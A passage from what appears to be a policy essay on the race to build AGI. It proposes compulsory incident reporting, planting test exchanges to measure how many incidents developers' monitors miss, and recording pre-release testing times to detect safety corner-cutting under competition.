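In their model of the AGI race, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes by encouraging private rivals to slow down. This result depends heavily on the state's aims, because it assumes that the government puts safety first. A government project meant to beat another country would add another competitor to the race, one better funded than most.

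There are even fewer states than companies to compare. By one count, American developers produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent. A researcher can't estimate the effect of rivalry from two countries that are both racing. Historical arms races would provide more cases, but the studies of airlines, hospitals and reactors don't cover that kind of competition.

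### Data that would help

Compulsory incident reports would be more useful than voluntary ones if companies also had to report how much people used each system. For agents, this could be hours of operation, with use inside the company counted separately. The rules would need a common definition of an incident, as aviation has. Governments have already begun to require reports of computer failures. According to *Unmitigated?*, financial companies in the EU must report major IT incidents to regulators, and a 2022 US law will require many large companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents once the government implements it.

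A regulator could also measure how many incidents a company misses. Suppose inspectors secretly plant 50 harmful exchanges in a developer's logs and its monitors find 30 of them, or 60 per cent. If the company reports 90 real incidents, the true number is probably about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6). The estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than planted ones. But it would stop a company from appearing safe just because it failed to look for incidents.

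Researchers could study competition more directly if developers had to record how long they tested each model before release. They could then check whether a company tests for less time than its own average when a rival has just launched a model. Suppose five companies each release six models a year, half of them soon after a rival's launch, and testing times typically vary by 10 days around each company's average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cut of 5 days, a study needs about

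2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 5)² = 63

releases of each kind, which would take just over four years. That is far more practical than waiting for accidents.

Comparing how long companies test their models when a rival is close behind and when none is would need care. Launches may cluster because several companies adopt the same new technique at about the same time, and a more dangerous model may need longer testing whatever rivals are doing. Researchers would therefore need the results of the safety tests as well as their length. Companies could also inflate the number of days by running weak tests. Developers should have to list the serious problems they knew about but had not fixed at release, so that researchers could check whether those lists grew longer when a rival was close behind.
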